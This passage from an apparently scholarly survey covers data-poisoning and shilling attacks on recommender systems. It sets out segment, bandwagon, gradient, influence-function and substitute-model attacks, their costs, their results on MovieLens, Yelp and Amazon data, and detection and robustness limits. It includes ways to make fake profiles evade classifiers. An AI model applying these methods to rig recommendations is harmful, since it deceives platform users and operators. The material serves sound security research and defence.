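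Suppose ten genuine users have rated both the target and *Alien*, each time one star above or below their own average, and the similarity between the two films is −0.2. Ten segment profiles would raise that similarity to about 0.92. Ten profiles with ordinary fillers would raise it only to about 0.55, which may partly explain why the bandwagon attack does so little here. The fillers' ratings are below the fake user's average, so the target becomes less similar to those films.

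Once the target resembles *Alien*, the recommender predicts a higher rating for the target from users who gave *Alien* a 5, and may predict a lower one from users who gave it a 2. The attacker therefore reaches the right audience without knowing who belongs to it. Mao and colleagues later used the same kind of co-occurrence in their "trigger items" of 2025.

### The horror-film test

To test the attack, Mobasher and colleagues chose five films from public lists of popular horror films and thrillers: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The target segment consisted of users who had rated any three of them 4 or 5. For each combination of three films that at least 50 users liked, the researchers used those films as the selected items in the fake profiles and measured the effect on 50 of those users.

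Williams and colleagues report that the segment attack raised item-based predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points with 1% fake users, or about ten profiles. The average attack produced no larger increase, even with up to fifteen times as many profiles. Mobasher and colleagues plot hit ratios for the fans on an axis that runs to 60%, and these were also much higher than after an average attack. A second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, confirmed the results.

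The comparison has two weaknesses. Williams and colleagues compared the segment attack's effect on horror fans with the average attack's effect on a general sample of users, so some of the gap could come from the difference between the two groups. They also gave each attack whichever filler size produced the largest shift, so the attacks used the same number of accounts but may have used different numbers of ratings.

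Williams and colleagues saw "nothing remarkable" in the segment attack's results over all users, and Williams reports that its average effect on them did not approach that of the average attack on the user-based method. At small filler sizes, however, it affected the fans more than any other attack did. The low filler ratings probably help here too, since a segment profile that becomes a neighbour contributes a rating 3.7 stars above the profile's own average, compared with about 1.4 stars for a profile whose fillers average 3.6.

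Mobasher and colleagues then defined fans as users who liked at least one, at least two, or at least three of the five films, and counted how often the target appeared in each group's top 17 recommendations, or 1% of the catalogue. The effect was larger under stricter definitions, but it was already strong among users who liked at least two of the films. A stricter definition also leaves fewer fans. Fifty fans are 5% of the users in this dataset, so even if all 50 saw the target on their lists, the hit ratio over all users would rise by only five percentage points.

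These results show that, at least for item-based systems, an attack that uses more knowledge does not always have a larger effect. Five titles from a public list shifted horror fans' predictions more than a table of film averages had shifted those of users in general. The average attack is still better for reaching as many people as possible on a user-based system, but an attacker who wants sales may care little about reach. Williams argues that recommending a children's fantasy to readers of motorcycle books attracts few buyers and may prompt complaints that expose the attack.

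An attack's success seems to depend on whether the attacker's information fits the algorithm. Film averages suit an attack on a user-based system, while an attack on an item-based system needs a list of films that the same people love. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, asked how much an attacker has to know about a domain, and also found that attacks could succeed with very little such knowledge. The DePaul group concluded in its journal article, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), that user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrids, which add other kinds of data to the ratings, may be more robust.

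Williams and colleagues had more success with probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a different kind of collaborative filtering. It sorts users into overlapping clusters and predicts from each cluster's combined profile, so no fake user can become anyone's direct neighbour. Small segment attacks affected it less than they affected either neighbour method. The damage levelled off beyond 5% fake users, but kept growing for the item-based method.

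### Strong profiles that are easy to spot

The low filler ratings that make a segment profile powerful also make it easier to detect. Williams and colleagues trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on two features of each profile. The first measures how far the profile's ratings are from the films' averages, with more weight on films that few people have rated. The second is the gap between the average of the profile's highest ratings and the average of its other ratings. In a segment profile, these averages are 5 and 1, so the gap is 4, the widest possible.

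In a 1% attack, the detector caught all nine fake profiles and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 of the 943 real users, giving a recall of 100% and a precision of about 93%. The researchers had trained it on segment attacks that used different films, so it could detect an attack on an unfamiliar segment, but its training had already covered the general pattern.

Bandwagon profiles are harder to pick out this way. Williams measured how much each feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. For a 5% attack, any feature could provide at most about 0.276 bits. The rating gap reached that maximum for segment profiles, so it separated them from real users almost perfectly, but it reached only 0.131 bits for bandwagon profiles. Profile length was the best clue to a bandwagon attack on average, but Williams averaged over profiles with ratings for 3% to 100% of the films. A bandwagon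 profile with 3% filler contains fewer than 60 ratings, so its length is well within the range of genuine users.

### The five points

- Knowledge: about five bestsellers and the overall average rating for the bandwagon attack; a few films that one group likes for the segment attack. Public lists supply the titles, and neither attack requires individual users' ratings or access to the model.
- Accounts and ratings: about 10 profiles in a 1% attack and 47 in a 5% attack. The bandwagon profiles in Williams's test contained about 56 ratings each, and the segment profiles in his user-based test about 54.
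- Computation: a few random draws per profile, with no model to train.
- Effect: on MovieLens 100K, the bandwagon attack nearly matched the average attack's shift of 1.7 against user-based neighbours with 5% fake users, but had little effect on the item-based method. A 1% segment attack raised item-based predictions by 0.6 for horror fans and had an unremarkable effect on users as a whole.
- Detection: recall of 100% and precision of about 93% for a 1% segment attack, with a detector trained on the same type of attack. Short bandwagon profiles leave weaker traces.

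## Gradient attacks with full knowledge of a matrix factorisation model, 2016

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who knows every rating by every user, the learning algorithm and its settings, whereas a segment attacker needs only a few film titles. This attacker can work out what the recommender will learn from a given set of fake profiles and adjust their ratings accordingly, while earlier attackers followed a fixed rule.

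### Ratings for a model that has yet to train on them

The attacker adds a fixed number of fake users. Each may rate at most $B$ items, with ratings between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ on a scale centred on zero. Write $\mathcal F$ for all the sets of fake profiles within these limits, $\hat r_{f,i}$ for fake user $f$'s rating of item $i$, and $\hat P_f$ for the embedding that training gives to that fake user. The attacker solves

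$$\max_{\hat R\in\mathcal F}\ G(P^*,Q^*)$$

where the embeddings minimise the usual matrix factorisation objective with the fake users' terms added:

$$(P^*,\hat P^*,Q^*)=\arg\min\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{real}}(r_{u,i}-P_u\cdot Q_i)^2+\sum_{(f,i)\ \text{fake}}(\hat r_{f,i}-\hat P_f\cdot Q_i)^2+\lambda\left(\|P\|^2+\|\hat P\|^2+\|Q\|^2\right)$$

The goal $G$ is a number that rises as the predictions for real users move the way the attacker wants. Li and colleagues use

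$$G=\mu_1\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}}(p'_{u,i}-p_{u,i})^2+\mu_2\sum_u w\,p'_{u,t}$$

The first sum measures how far the attack disturbs the system's predictions overall, and the second adds up the predicted ratings of the target item $t$, weighted by $w$. The attack promotes the item (a push) if $\mu_2$ is positive and demotes it (a nuke) if $\mu_2$ is negative. An attacker who only wants to make the recommender useless sets $\mu_2$ to zero. To promote an item but leave a "light trace", the attacker makes $\mu_1$ negative, which penalises changes to the other recommendations.

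There are too many possible sets of fake profiles to try them all. Even in the simpler case of clicks, where each entry is either 0 or 1, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) count $2^{30{,}000}$ possible sets for 100 fake users and 300 items in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. Li and colleagues therefore start from random profiles and improve them step by step. This requires a gradient, which is a list of how much $G$ changes for a small change in each fake rating.

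### From one fake rating to an item's embedding

A fake rating affects real users' predictions only through training, so the gradient has to pass through the training procedure. Alternating minimisation makes this manageable. It fixes the item embeddings and solves for the user embeddings, then fixes those and solves for the items, and repeats until nothing changes. At that point, adjusting any single embedding would only worsen the fit, so the derivative of the training objective with respect to each embedding is zero. For item $i$, this optimality condition is

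$$\lambda Q_i=\sum_u(r_{u,i}-P_u\cdot Q_i)P_u+\sum_f(\hat r_{f,i}-\hat P_f\cdot Q_i)\hat P_f$$

where the sums run over the real and fake users who rated the item. Collecting the terms in $Q_i$ gives

$$Q_i=A_i^{-1}\Big(\sum_u r_{u,i}P_u+\sum_f\hat r_{f,i}\hat P_f\Big),\qquad A_i=\lambda I+\sum_u P_uP_u^\top+\sum_f\hat P_f\hat P_f^\top$$

with $I$ for the identity matrix. If the user embeddings stay fixed, the item's embedding is a linear function of the fake rating, and the derivatives are

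$$\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial\hat r_{f,i}}=A_i^{-1}\hat P_f,\qquad\frac{\partial p_{u,i}}{\partial\hat r_{f,i}}=P_u^\top A_i^{-1}\hat P_f$$

Suppose each embedding is a single number, $\lambda=1$, and ratings run from −2 to 2. Two real users with embedding 1 have rated a film 1 and 0. A fake user with embedding 1 also rates it, so $A=1+1+1+1=4$. If the fake rating is 0, the film's embedding is $(1+0+0)/4=0.25$. Raising the fake rating to 2 changes the embedding to $(1+0+2)/4=0.75$, which matches the derivative of 0.25 per rating point.

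The predicted rating for Ann, a real user with embedding 1.6 who has not seen the film, rises from $1.6\times0.25=0.4$ to $1.6\times0.75=1.2$. For a user with the opposite taste and an embedding of −1, the prediction falls from −0.25 to −0.75. If 20 real users with embedding 1 had rated the film, $A$ would be 22 and the same fake rating would move the film's embedding by only 0.09. Films with few ratings are the easiest to move here, as they were in Lam and Riedl's user-based system.

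### Two ways to build the profiles

The basic attack, projected gradient ascent, begins with random ratings of random items. The attacker trains the model on the real and fake data, computes the gradient, and moves every fake rating a small step in the direction that increases $G$. The attacker then resets any rating outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats these steps, including the training, until the profiles converge. This method optimises only the ratings. Finding the best $B$ items for each profile is much harder, so Li and colleagues draw the items at random.

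Real users do not choose films at random, and a defender can notice the difference. The second version therefore samples profiles from a distribution that favours ordinary-looking ratings:

$$\Pr(\hat R)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{f,i}\frac{(\hat r_{f,i}-\bar r_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\beta G\Big)$$

Here $\bar r_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of real users' ratings of item $i$. The first term favours ratings close to the item's average, the second favours profiles that serve the attack, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, follows the gradient of the expression in the brackets and adds random noise at each step. The attacker then keeps the $B$ ratings furthest from zero in each profile.

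### What the gradient leaves out

Both versions hold the user embeddings fixed when they compute the derivative, although retraining changes those as well. Tang and colleagues write the complete gradient as

$$\nabla_{\hat R}G=\frac{\partial G}{\partial\hat R}+\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat R}$$

where the second term captures the effect of the fake data on the trained parameters $\theta^*$. They found that Li and colleagues' attack and three later ones all ignored this term, which makes the attacks weaker than they could be.

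The omission matters a great deal for a simple push. Only the target item's embedding enters the goal, and with user embeddings fixed, only ratings of the target can change it, so the gradient for every filler rating is zero. Projected gradient ascent then leaves the fillers at their random starting values, much as in a random attack. In the sampling version, the fillers scatter around each item's average, much as in an average attack. The formula therefore uses very little of the database to choose the fillers, even though the attacker has all of it.

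Fillers matter because they largely determine the fake user's embedding. In the example above, if the fillers gave the fake user an embedding of 0.2, a top rating would leave Ann's prediction at about 0.74 instead of 1.2. With an embedding of −1, a top rating would lower her prediction to −0.4.

Tang and colleagues recover the missing term by treating training as a chain of small updates and differentiating through each one. The attacker has to store the model's parameters at every step, and both memory and extra computing time grow in proportion to the number of steps. They tested the method on synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, and attacked the same model they had used to compute the profiles. Differentiating through all 100 training steps gave an HR@10 of 56.8%, compared with 36.8% for only the last five. On a small neural network, however, using all 100 steps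 did not give the best result, possibly because a slightly inaccurate gradient can steer the search away from a poor solution.

Attacks on deep models take even more computation. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), solving for the attack directly can take thousands of rounds of retraining, which is impractical on a large recommender.

### The MovieLens tests

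Li and colleagues used a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, and kept users with at least 20 ratings. They shifted the rating scale to run from −2 to 2 and chose a target at random from the films with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. They varied the share of fake profiles and tested general disturbance, push and nuke attacks, and combinations of these.

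In the nuke attack, the film's average prediction fell from 0.8 to about −0.3, a drop of 1.1 points. When the attacker also tried to leave the other predictions alone, it fell only to about −0.1, so the drop was about 0.2 points, or a fifth, smaller. When the aim was to disturb predictions in general, projected gradient ascent changed them most and the sampling version slightly less. Li and colleagues found similar patterns with nuclear norm minimisation, another way to fit a simple matrix to the ratings, but it needs more computation, so they tested it on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films.

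Both versions beat the weak baseline that Li and colleagues used, "uniform attacks" in which fake users give random ratings to random items. Such profiles seldom include the target and do not favour it when they do. Lam and Riedl's random attack always gives the target the highest rating, so it would have been a better test of whether the extra knowledge was useful.

Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the profiles looked normal, comparing the items that fake and real users had rated. The test distinguished the gradient profiles from real ones ($p<0.05$) but did not distinguish the sampled profiles from real ones ($p$ about 0.7). This is limited evidence of camouflage, since the researchers had chosen $\beta=0.6$ partly because the result of this test levelled off there, and a defender can examine much more than the choice of items.

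Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) ran a harder test of both attacks in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. They gave the attacker full knowledge and used ratings from Amazon Digital Music (8,844 users) and the review site Yelp (11,534 users), with 20 fillers per profile and ten random targets. For each attack, they then trained a classifier on 800 of its fake profiles and 800 genuine ones, removed every user the classifier flagged, and measured the hit ratio again. Without an attack, the HR@10 was below 0.2% on both datasets.

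| Dataset | Fake users | Gradient, HR@10 | Sampling, HR@10 | Gradient, after removal | Sampling, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Music | 1% | 18.0% | 19.9% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Music | 5% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Yelp | 1% | 41.6% | 41.0% | 11.4% | 15.9% |
| Yelp | 5% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 40.8% | 42.2% |

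Using ordinary-looking ratings barely weakened the attack here, which makes sense if the gradient never improved the fillers. These ratings helped the attacker once the classifier was in place, but the sampling attack still lost more than half its effect on the music data with 1% fake users.

The choice of goal also limited both attacks. Li and colleagues' push raises the target's predicted rating for all users, including those who will never have it near their top ten. Fang and colleagues designed an attack that aims at the top-ten list and concentrates on the users with the most influence on the target's predictions. With 1% fake users, this attack reached 25.7% on the music data and 44.2% on Yelp.

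### What the attacker must hold, and what a defender can learn

Li and colleagues' attacker needs the following:

- the complete table of real ratings, with a record of who rated what;
- the training objective, the length of the embeddings and the value of $\lambda$;
- enough computing power to retrain the model after every change to the fake profiles;
- accounts that can enter the ratings before the recommender next trains.

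The list omits the trained embeddings because an attacker who has the first three items can compute them. The computed embeddings may differ somewhat from those in the live model, since alternating minimisation can reach different solutions from different starting points. Later attackers work from a substitute model trained on whatever data they can collect, instead of the real one.

Few outsiders could meet these conditions. Li and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that an adversary knows how the system works. They add that an insider could reveal the algorithm and its settings. A defence that withstands the best attack possible with full knowledge should also withstand attackers who know less.

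Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, tested a defence against the 2016 gradient attack. Their defence briefly retrains the model on a user's nearest neighbours before it makes a recommendation, in the hope that few of those neighbours are fake. On a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, they added about 3% fake users to promote five unpopular films. The attack gave these films an average HR@50 of 92.8% on an undefended matrix factorisation model and 0.4% on one with their defence. With three earlier defences, the figure was between 19.7% and 45.3%.

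In the same experiment, however, the random and average attacks both did better than the gradient attack against the undefended model, reaching 97.6% and 99.8% with a similar budget of accounts and ratings. On Yelp, with lists of 500, the random attack again did slightly better than the gradient attack (97.5% against 95.4%), but the average attack reached only 16.3%. These results count against the hypothesis that more knowledge and computation bring more exposure. They do not refute it for gradient attacks in general, because this one uses an incomplete gradient and aims at predicted ratings instead of lists. To find a true upper limit, a defender would need a stronger optimiser that recomputes the profiles with the defence in place.

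### Limits that hold for every attack

A theorem can cover attacks that nobody has yet devised. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit on how much a given share of fake profiles can distort predictions on average. Their recommender predicts a probability for each possible rating. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the predictions with and without fake data. If fake profiles make up a share $r$ of all profiles, the average distortion over the first $n$ products a user rates satisfies

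$$\text{distortion}\le\frac1n\ln\frac1{1-r}$$

On a rating scale from 0 to 1, this limits the root-mean-square change in predicted ratings to $\sqrt{\ln(1/(1-r))/(2n)}$. Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. With 10% fake data, it can keep at least 75% accuracy if new users must rate 21 products before receiving recommendations.

The limit holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know both the algorithm and every honest rating. However, it holds only for linear algorithms, meaning those for which the distribution learned from two sets of profiles together is the average of the distributions learned from each, weighted by the sets' sizes. The theorem also assumes that the user's ratings follow the distribution learned from the honest data. As such a user rates more products, the distribution learned from the fake profiles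 fits those ratings less well, and the algorithm gives it less weight.

Kernel density estimation, which spreads some probability around each known profile, is linear. A looser version of the limit applies to algorithms that become linear as the data grow, provided that honest and fake profiles are independent random draws. These algorithms include a form of naive Bayes and, under certain assumptions, probabilistic latent semantic analysis, which had resisted attack in Williams and colleagues' tests.

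Nearest-neighbour methods can exceed the limit. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which half the profiles are fake and the root-mean-square change stays at about 0.24 however many products the user rates. They also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films, with 4,000 honest profiles and between 444 and 4,000 fake ones that promoted half the films. Kernel density estimation and naive Bayes stayed below the limit, but the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it.

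The limit applies to an average, so an attacker who cares about one product can still do well. Multiplying by $n$ shows that the total distortion over all $n$ products can be as high as $\ln(1/(1-r))$, and the limit allows all of it to fall on a single product. With 10% fake data, that product's prediction could change by up to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.9 stars out of five, no matter how many products the user has rated.

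Neither version of the theorem establishes a limit for the model that Li and colleagues attacked. Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, studied matrix factorisation directly. They call an attack targeted if its profiles fit the pattern of genuine tastes except on a few items, and they put the average, bandwagon and segment attacks in this group. If $F$ fake users each target at most $s$ items, the root-mean-square error over the whole matrix is at most

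$$4\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{sF}{N}}+C\Lambda\left(\frac{(n+F)\,d\log(n+F)}{N}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $N$ is the number of known ratings, $n$ now stands for the number of real users, $d$ is the length of the embeddings and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With 47 fake profiles, one target each, 100,000 ratings and $\Lambda=2$, the first term is about 0.17. The second shrinks as ratings accumulate, but without a value for $C$ the formula gives no usable number for a particular site. Wang and Xu found less protection against "mass attacks", such as the random attack, whose profiles depart from genuine tastes on many items. The error for honest users then stays small only if there are few attackers.

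The result assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which Li and colleagues consider rarely true in practice. It also concerns the error over all items. Like the mean absolute error in Lam and Riedl's tests, this error can stay small while the attacker's film reaches a large share of users' lists.

### The five points

- Knowledge: all real ratings, the training objective and its settings. The sampling version also uses each item's mean and spread, which the attacker can compute from the ratings.
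- Accounts and ratings: a chosen share of fake users with at most $B$ ratings each. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a 1% attack on the music data meant about 88 accounts with 20 fillers each, and in Xu and colleagues' test, 3% of about 6,000 users meant roughly 180 accounts.
- Computation: one complete training run for every update of the fake profiles, plus the gradient. Li and colleagues report no running times. An exact gradient also requires the attacker to store the model at every training step.
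- Effect: with 1% fake users, an HR@10 of 18% to 20% on Amazon Digital Music and 41% to 42% on Yelp, from below 0.2%. On MovieLens, a nuke lowered a film's average prediction by about 1.1 points. In the later MovieLens test, random and average attacks achieved higher hit ratios.
- Detection: a t-test on the choice of items exposes the gradient profiles but not the sampled ones. Removing users flagged by a trained classifier cut the hit ratio of a 1% attack by between 54% and 83%.

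## Attacks computed on a substitute model, 2019 to 2026

Outsiders rarely know a site's algorithm or its settings, but they can often collect ratings, reviews or follower lists from public pages. From 2019 onwards, researchers studied attackers who train their own recommender on such data. The attacker uses this substitute model, whose gradients are available, to compute fake profiles, then enters them on the real site, hoping they will work there too.

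### A gradient from repeated trial runs

*Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2019) studies an attacker who knows the form of the victim model and its training objective, and can find out how any set of fake profiles would change the predictions, but cannot calculate a gradient. The victim in the experiments is a matrix factorisation model, so the attacker assumes that every score is the inner product of a user embedding and an item embedding. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), describes the experiments in detail.

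The attack starts with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces samples and the other tries to tell them from real data. It yields 64 realistic profiles, which the attacker then adjusts. On MovieLens 100K these profiles have 107,648 entries, so testing each entry separately would mean refitting the model more than 100,000 times for a single step. Christakopoulou and Banerjee instead choose a few patterns of change $D_1,\dots,D_K$, each of which alters the whole table of fake ratings $\hat R$ slightly. If $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, the estimated gradient is

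$$\nabla f(\hat R)\approx\frac1\alpha\sum_{h=1}^{K}\big[f(\hat R+\alpha D_h)-f(\hat R)\big]D_h$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the trial changes. The patterns come from a singular value decomposition of the fake ratings, which splits the table into simple layers. With five patterns, each step takes six evaluations, and each evaluation takes five rounds of alternating minimisation. A run of 21 steps therefore needs 630 rounds. The estimate captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the five patterns.

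The attack was tested on demoting films, and it removed a user's most recommended film from the top ten in 53 of 55 trials. Lowering a film's average prediction over all users was much harder. Only 6 of 29 films fell by the intended one point, and another 6 did not fall at all. Moving an item's embedding raises some users' predictions and lowers others', as it did for Ann and the user with the opposite taste. When the attacker targeted only the user with the highest predicted rating for *The Joy Luck Club*, predictions fell by an average of 8 points for the five users with the highest predicted ratings and rose by about 6 for the five with the lowest. Shifts this large are possible only because the model does not limit its predictions to the five-point rating scale.

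Christakopoulou and Banerjee acknowledge that their attacker must query predicted scores and that the recommender must retrain after every step. On a live site, the attacker would have to revise the fake accounts repeatedly and wait for the system to update each time. The attacker can avoid this by refitting a private copy of the recommender, but must then have the ratings data and guess the model correctly.

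### Influential users, one profile at a time

Fang, Gong and Liu's attack of 2020, from *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also assumes matrix factorisation, but it aims at places in the top ten. Ratings are whole numbers and each profile may contain at most 20 fillers, which makes the exact problem intractable. The attack first relaxes it. A profile temporarily gives every item in the catalogue a rating $w_i$ that can take any value between zero and the maximum, and the attacker minimises

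$$\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}g(p_{u,i}-p_{u,t})+\eta\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad g(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

Here $\Gamma_u$ is user $u$'s current top ten, $t$ is the target item and $S$ is the set of real users the attack tries to reach. The second term keeps most of the ratings small. With the chosen value $b=0.01$, $g$ is about 0.99 if a listed item leads the target by 0.05 points and about 0.01 if it trails by the same amount. The first term therefore roughly counts the listed items that still rank above the target.

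To choose $S$, Fang and colleagues estimate how strongly each real user affects predictions for the target. Deleting user $k$'s rating of item $j$ and retraining would give the answer for one rating, but doing this for half a million ratings is out of the question. An influence function approximates the change in user $o$'s prediction without retraining:

$$\Phi\approx\frac1{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta p_{o,t}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_{k,j}$$

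where $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $\ell_{k,j}$ is the model's error on the deleted rating and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attacker adds up the absolute changes over all users $o$ and over everything user $k$ has rated, then keeps the 400 users with the highest totals. The paper proves that its selection procedure achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible influence. In fact it achieves all of it, since the paper defines a group's influence as the sum of its members'.

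The attacker then solves for one fake profile, keeps the 20 items with the largest $w_i$ as fillers, and gives the target the highest rating. The attacker discards the computed filler ratings and draws new ones around each item's real average, so the profile is an average attack with carefully chosen fillers. The attacker adds each profile to the data before computing the next, so later profiles can take account of earlier ones. A 1% attack on the Amazon music data requires 88 rounds.

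Like Li and colleagues in 2016, Fang and colleagues hold the real users' embeddings fixed when they calculate the gradient. Their gradient is still somewhat useful for choosing fillers, because the loss compares the target with items on users' lists, and a fake rating can move those items' embeddings.

The table gives hit ratios for lists of ten recommendations, and its last column gives the ratios after a trained classifier had removed the users it flagged. The sampling attack is the better disguised of the two 2016 methods.

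| Dataset | Fake users | Sampling attack, 2016 | Aimed at 400 random users | Aimed at all users | Aimed at 400 influential users | Influential, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Music | 1% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 12.2% |
| Music | 5% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 37.0% |
| Yelp | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
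| Yelp | 1% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Yelp | 5% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 45.0% |

The better-aimed attack had its largest advantage when the attacker had few accounts. With 27 fake accounts on the music data, it reached almost four times as many users as the 2016 attack. With about 440 accounts, it reached only 5% more. The influence calculation added little, since aiming at all users worked nearly as well. Fang and colleagues did not test the random or average attack. The 2016 gradient attack is a rough stand-in because it uses random fillers, and it did about as well as the sampling attack.

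The classifier missed a large share of the fake profiles even though it had trained on profiles from the same attack. Removing the profiles it flagged cut the hit ratio of a 1% attack by 53% on the music data and 59% on Yelp. After the removal, the newer attack's hit ratio was still higher than the sampling attack's, but by only two or three percentage points.

In the partial-knowledge test, the attacker knows that the victim uses matrix factorisation but not the length of its embeddings, and sees only some of the ratings. The researchers selected those ratings by starting at the target item and moving out to the people who had rated it, then to the other items those people had rated, and so on. The attack grew stronger as the attacker saw more ratings, and it beat the sampling attack throughout. A wrong guess about the embedding length made little difference. This is a mild test of a substitute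 model, because the attacker has the right kind of model and the ratings closest to the target.

### What an exact gradient costs

Tang and colleagues showed on synthetic data that an attack is weaker when it ignores how the fake profiles affect training. They found the same on check-in data from the social network Gowalla, with 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. Profiles computed with the 2016 shortcut did much worse against most victim recommenders than profiles computed on the same kind of model by accounting for the last 10% of the training steps.

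Tang and colleagues call this way of accounting for training steps unrolling. It takes memory and extra time in proportion to the number of steps. For example, embeddings of 128 numbers each for all of Gowalla's users and venues take about 14 megabytes, so 100 steps need about 1.4 gigabytes, which is manageable. For a platform with a million users and a million items, the same 100 steps would need about 100 gigabytes. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) unrolls only the last step.

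An attacker can also save memory by choosing a substitute model whose training doesn't have to be unrolled. Tang and colleagues built an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and fed it each item's column of clicks. Fake clicks enter its predictions directly, which gives a usable gradient. Unrolling this model's training makes the gradient more exact for the substitute, but on Gowalla it did not improve the attack on other victim models in most cases.

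In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang and colleagues attack deep recommenders without computing the gradient with respect to the fake ratings. The attacker instead trains a "poison model" to simulate the victim after a successful attack. Training starts normally, then continues with an extra loss term that rewards high scores for the target. The model predicts what a new fake user would like, and the highest-scoring items become that user's fillers. Each time the attacker uses an item, its chance of being selected again falls, for example by a tenth, so that the profiles do not all resemble one another. By default the attacker retrains the poison model for every fake account, but can also generate several accounts at once with less control.

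Huang and colleagues attacked a neural version of matrix factorisation. On MovieLens 1M, with 5% fake users, randomly chosen target films reached a hit ratio of 0.99%, 1.2 times the best rival attack's result. About 300 fake accounts thus got a film recommended to about 60 people, roughly ten more than the best rival attack did. An attacker who saw only 30% of the ratings still achieved 0.92%. On MovieLens 100K, an attacker who did not know the network's architecture got random targets recommended to about 5.5 times more users than before the attack.

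### Profiles that lose force on another model

Tang and colleagues also measured how well profiles computed on matrix factorisation worked against six victim models. They added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the number of real users, to promote five venues at once, and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations. Popular venues here are the 5% with the most clicks, and rare venues are the half with the fewest.

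| Victim | Popular, before | Popular, after | Rare, before | Rare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (the substitute) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| User autoencoder (Mult-VAE) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| Embeddings compared by distance | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
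| Item-based neighbours | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

For popular venues, the gain ranged from 0.8 percentage points on the neural model to 10.6 on item-based neighbours, compared with 3.9 on the substitute model for which the attacker had computed the profiles. The attack thus transferred very well to some victim models and hardly at all to another, and the attacker could not have predicted which from the result on the substitute. Random clicks sometimes worked too, but their effect varied widely between victim models.

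Rare venues gained most in relative terms but stayed near the bottom. A random list of 50 would include at least one of five given venues about 1.8% of the time, so the attack raised these venues only to about chance level. Lam and Riedl had found that little-known films were the easiest to push. The two results are compatible if a rare item's embedding is easy to move but starts far from most users, which is Tang and colleagues' tentative explanation for why rare venues did poorly.

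Attacks also transfer unevenly to more recent models. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens 1M, again with matrix factorisation as the substitute. The attack raised the hit ratio for lists of ten by 32% on matrix factorisation, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. The paper also tested a more elaborate substitute, LightGCN, which blends each embedding with those of its neighbours in the network of users and items. Profiles computed on LightGCN worked better against LightGCN but worse against matrix factorisation and two other victims. Xie and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks overfit by exploiting quirks of the substitute that the victim may not share.

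### Aiming at the least favourable nearby model

Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a step to the two-level problem. Instead of optimising the profiles for the trained substitute $\theta^*$, the attacker looks for a slightly altered version of it on which the current profiles work worst, and improves them against that:

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\delta)$$

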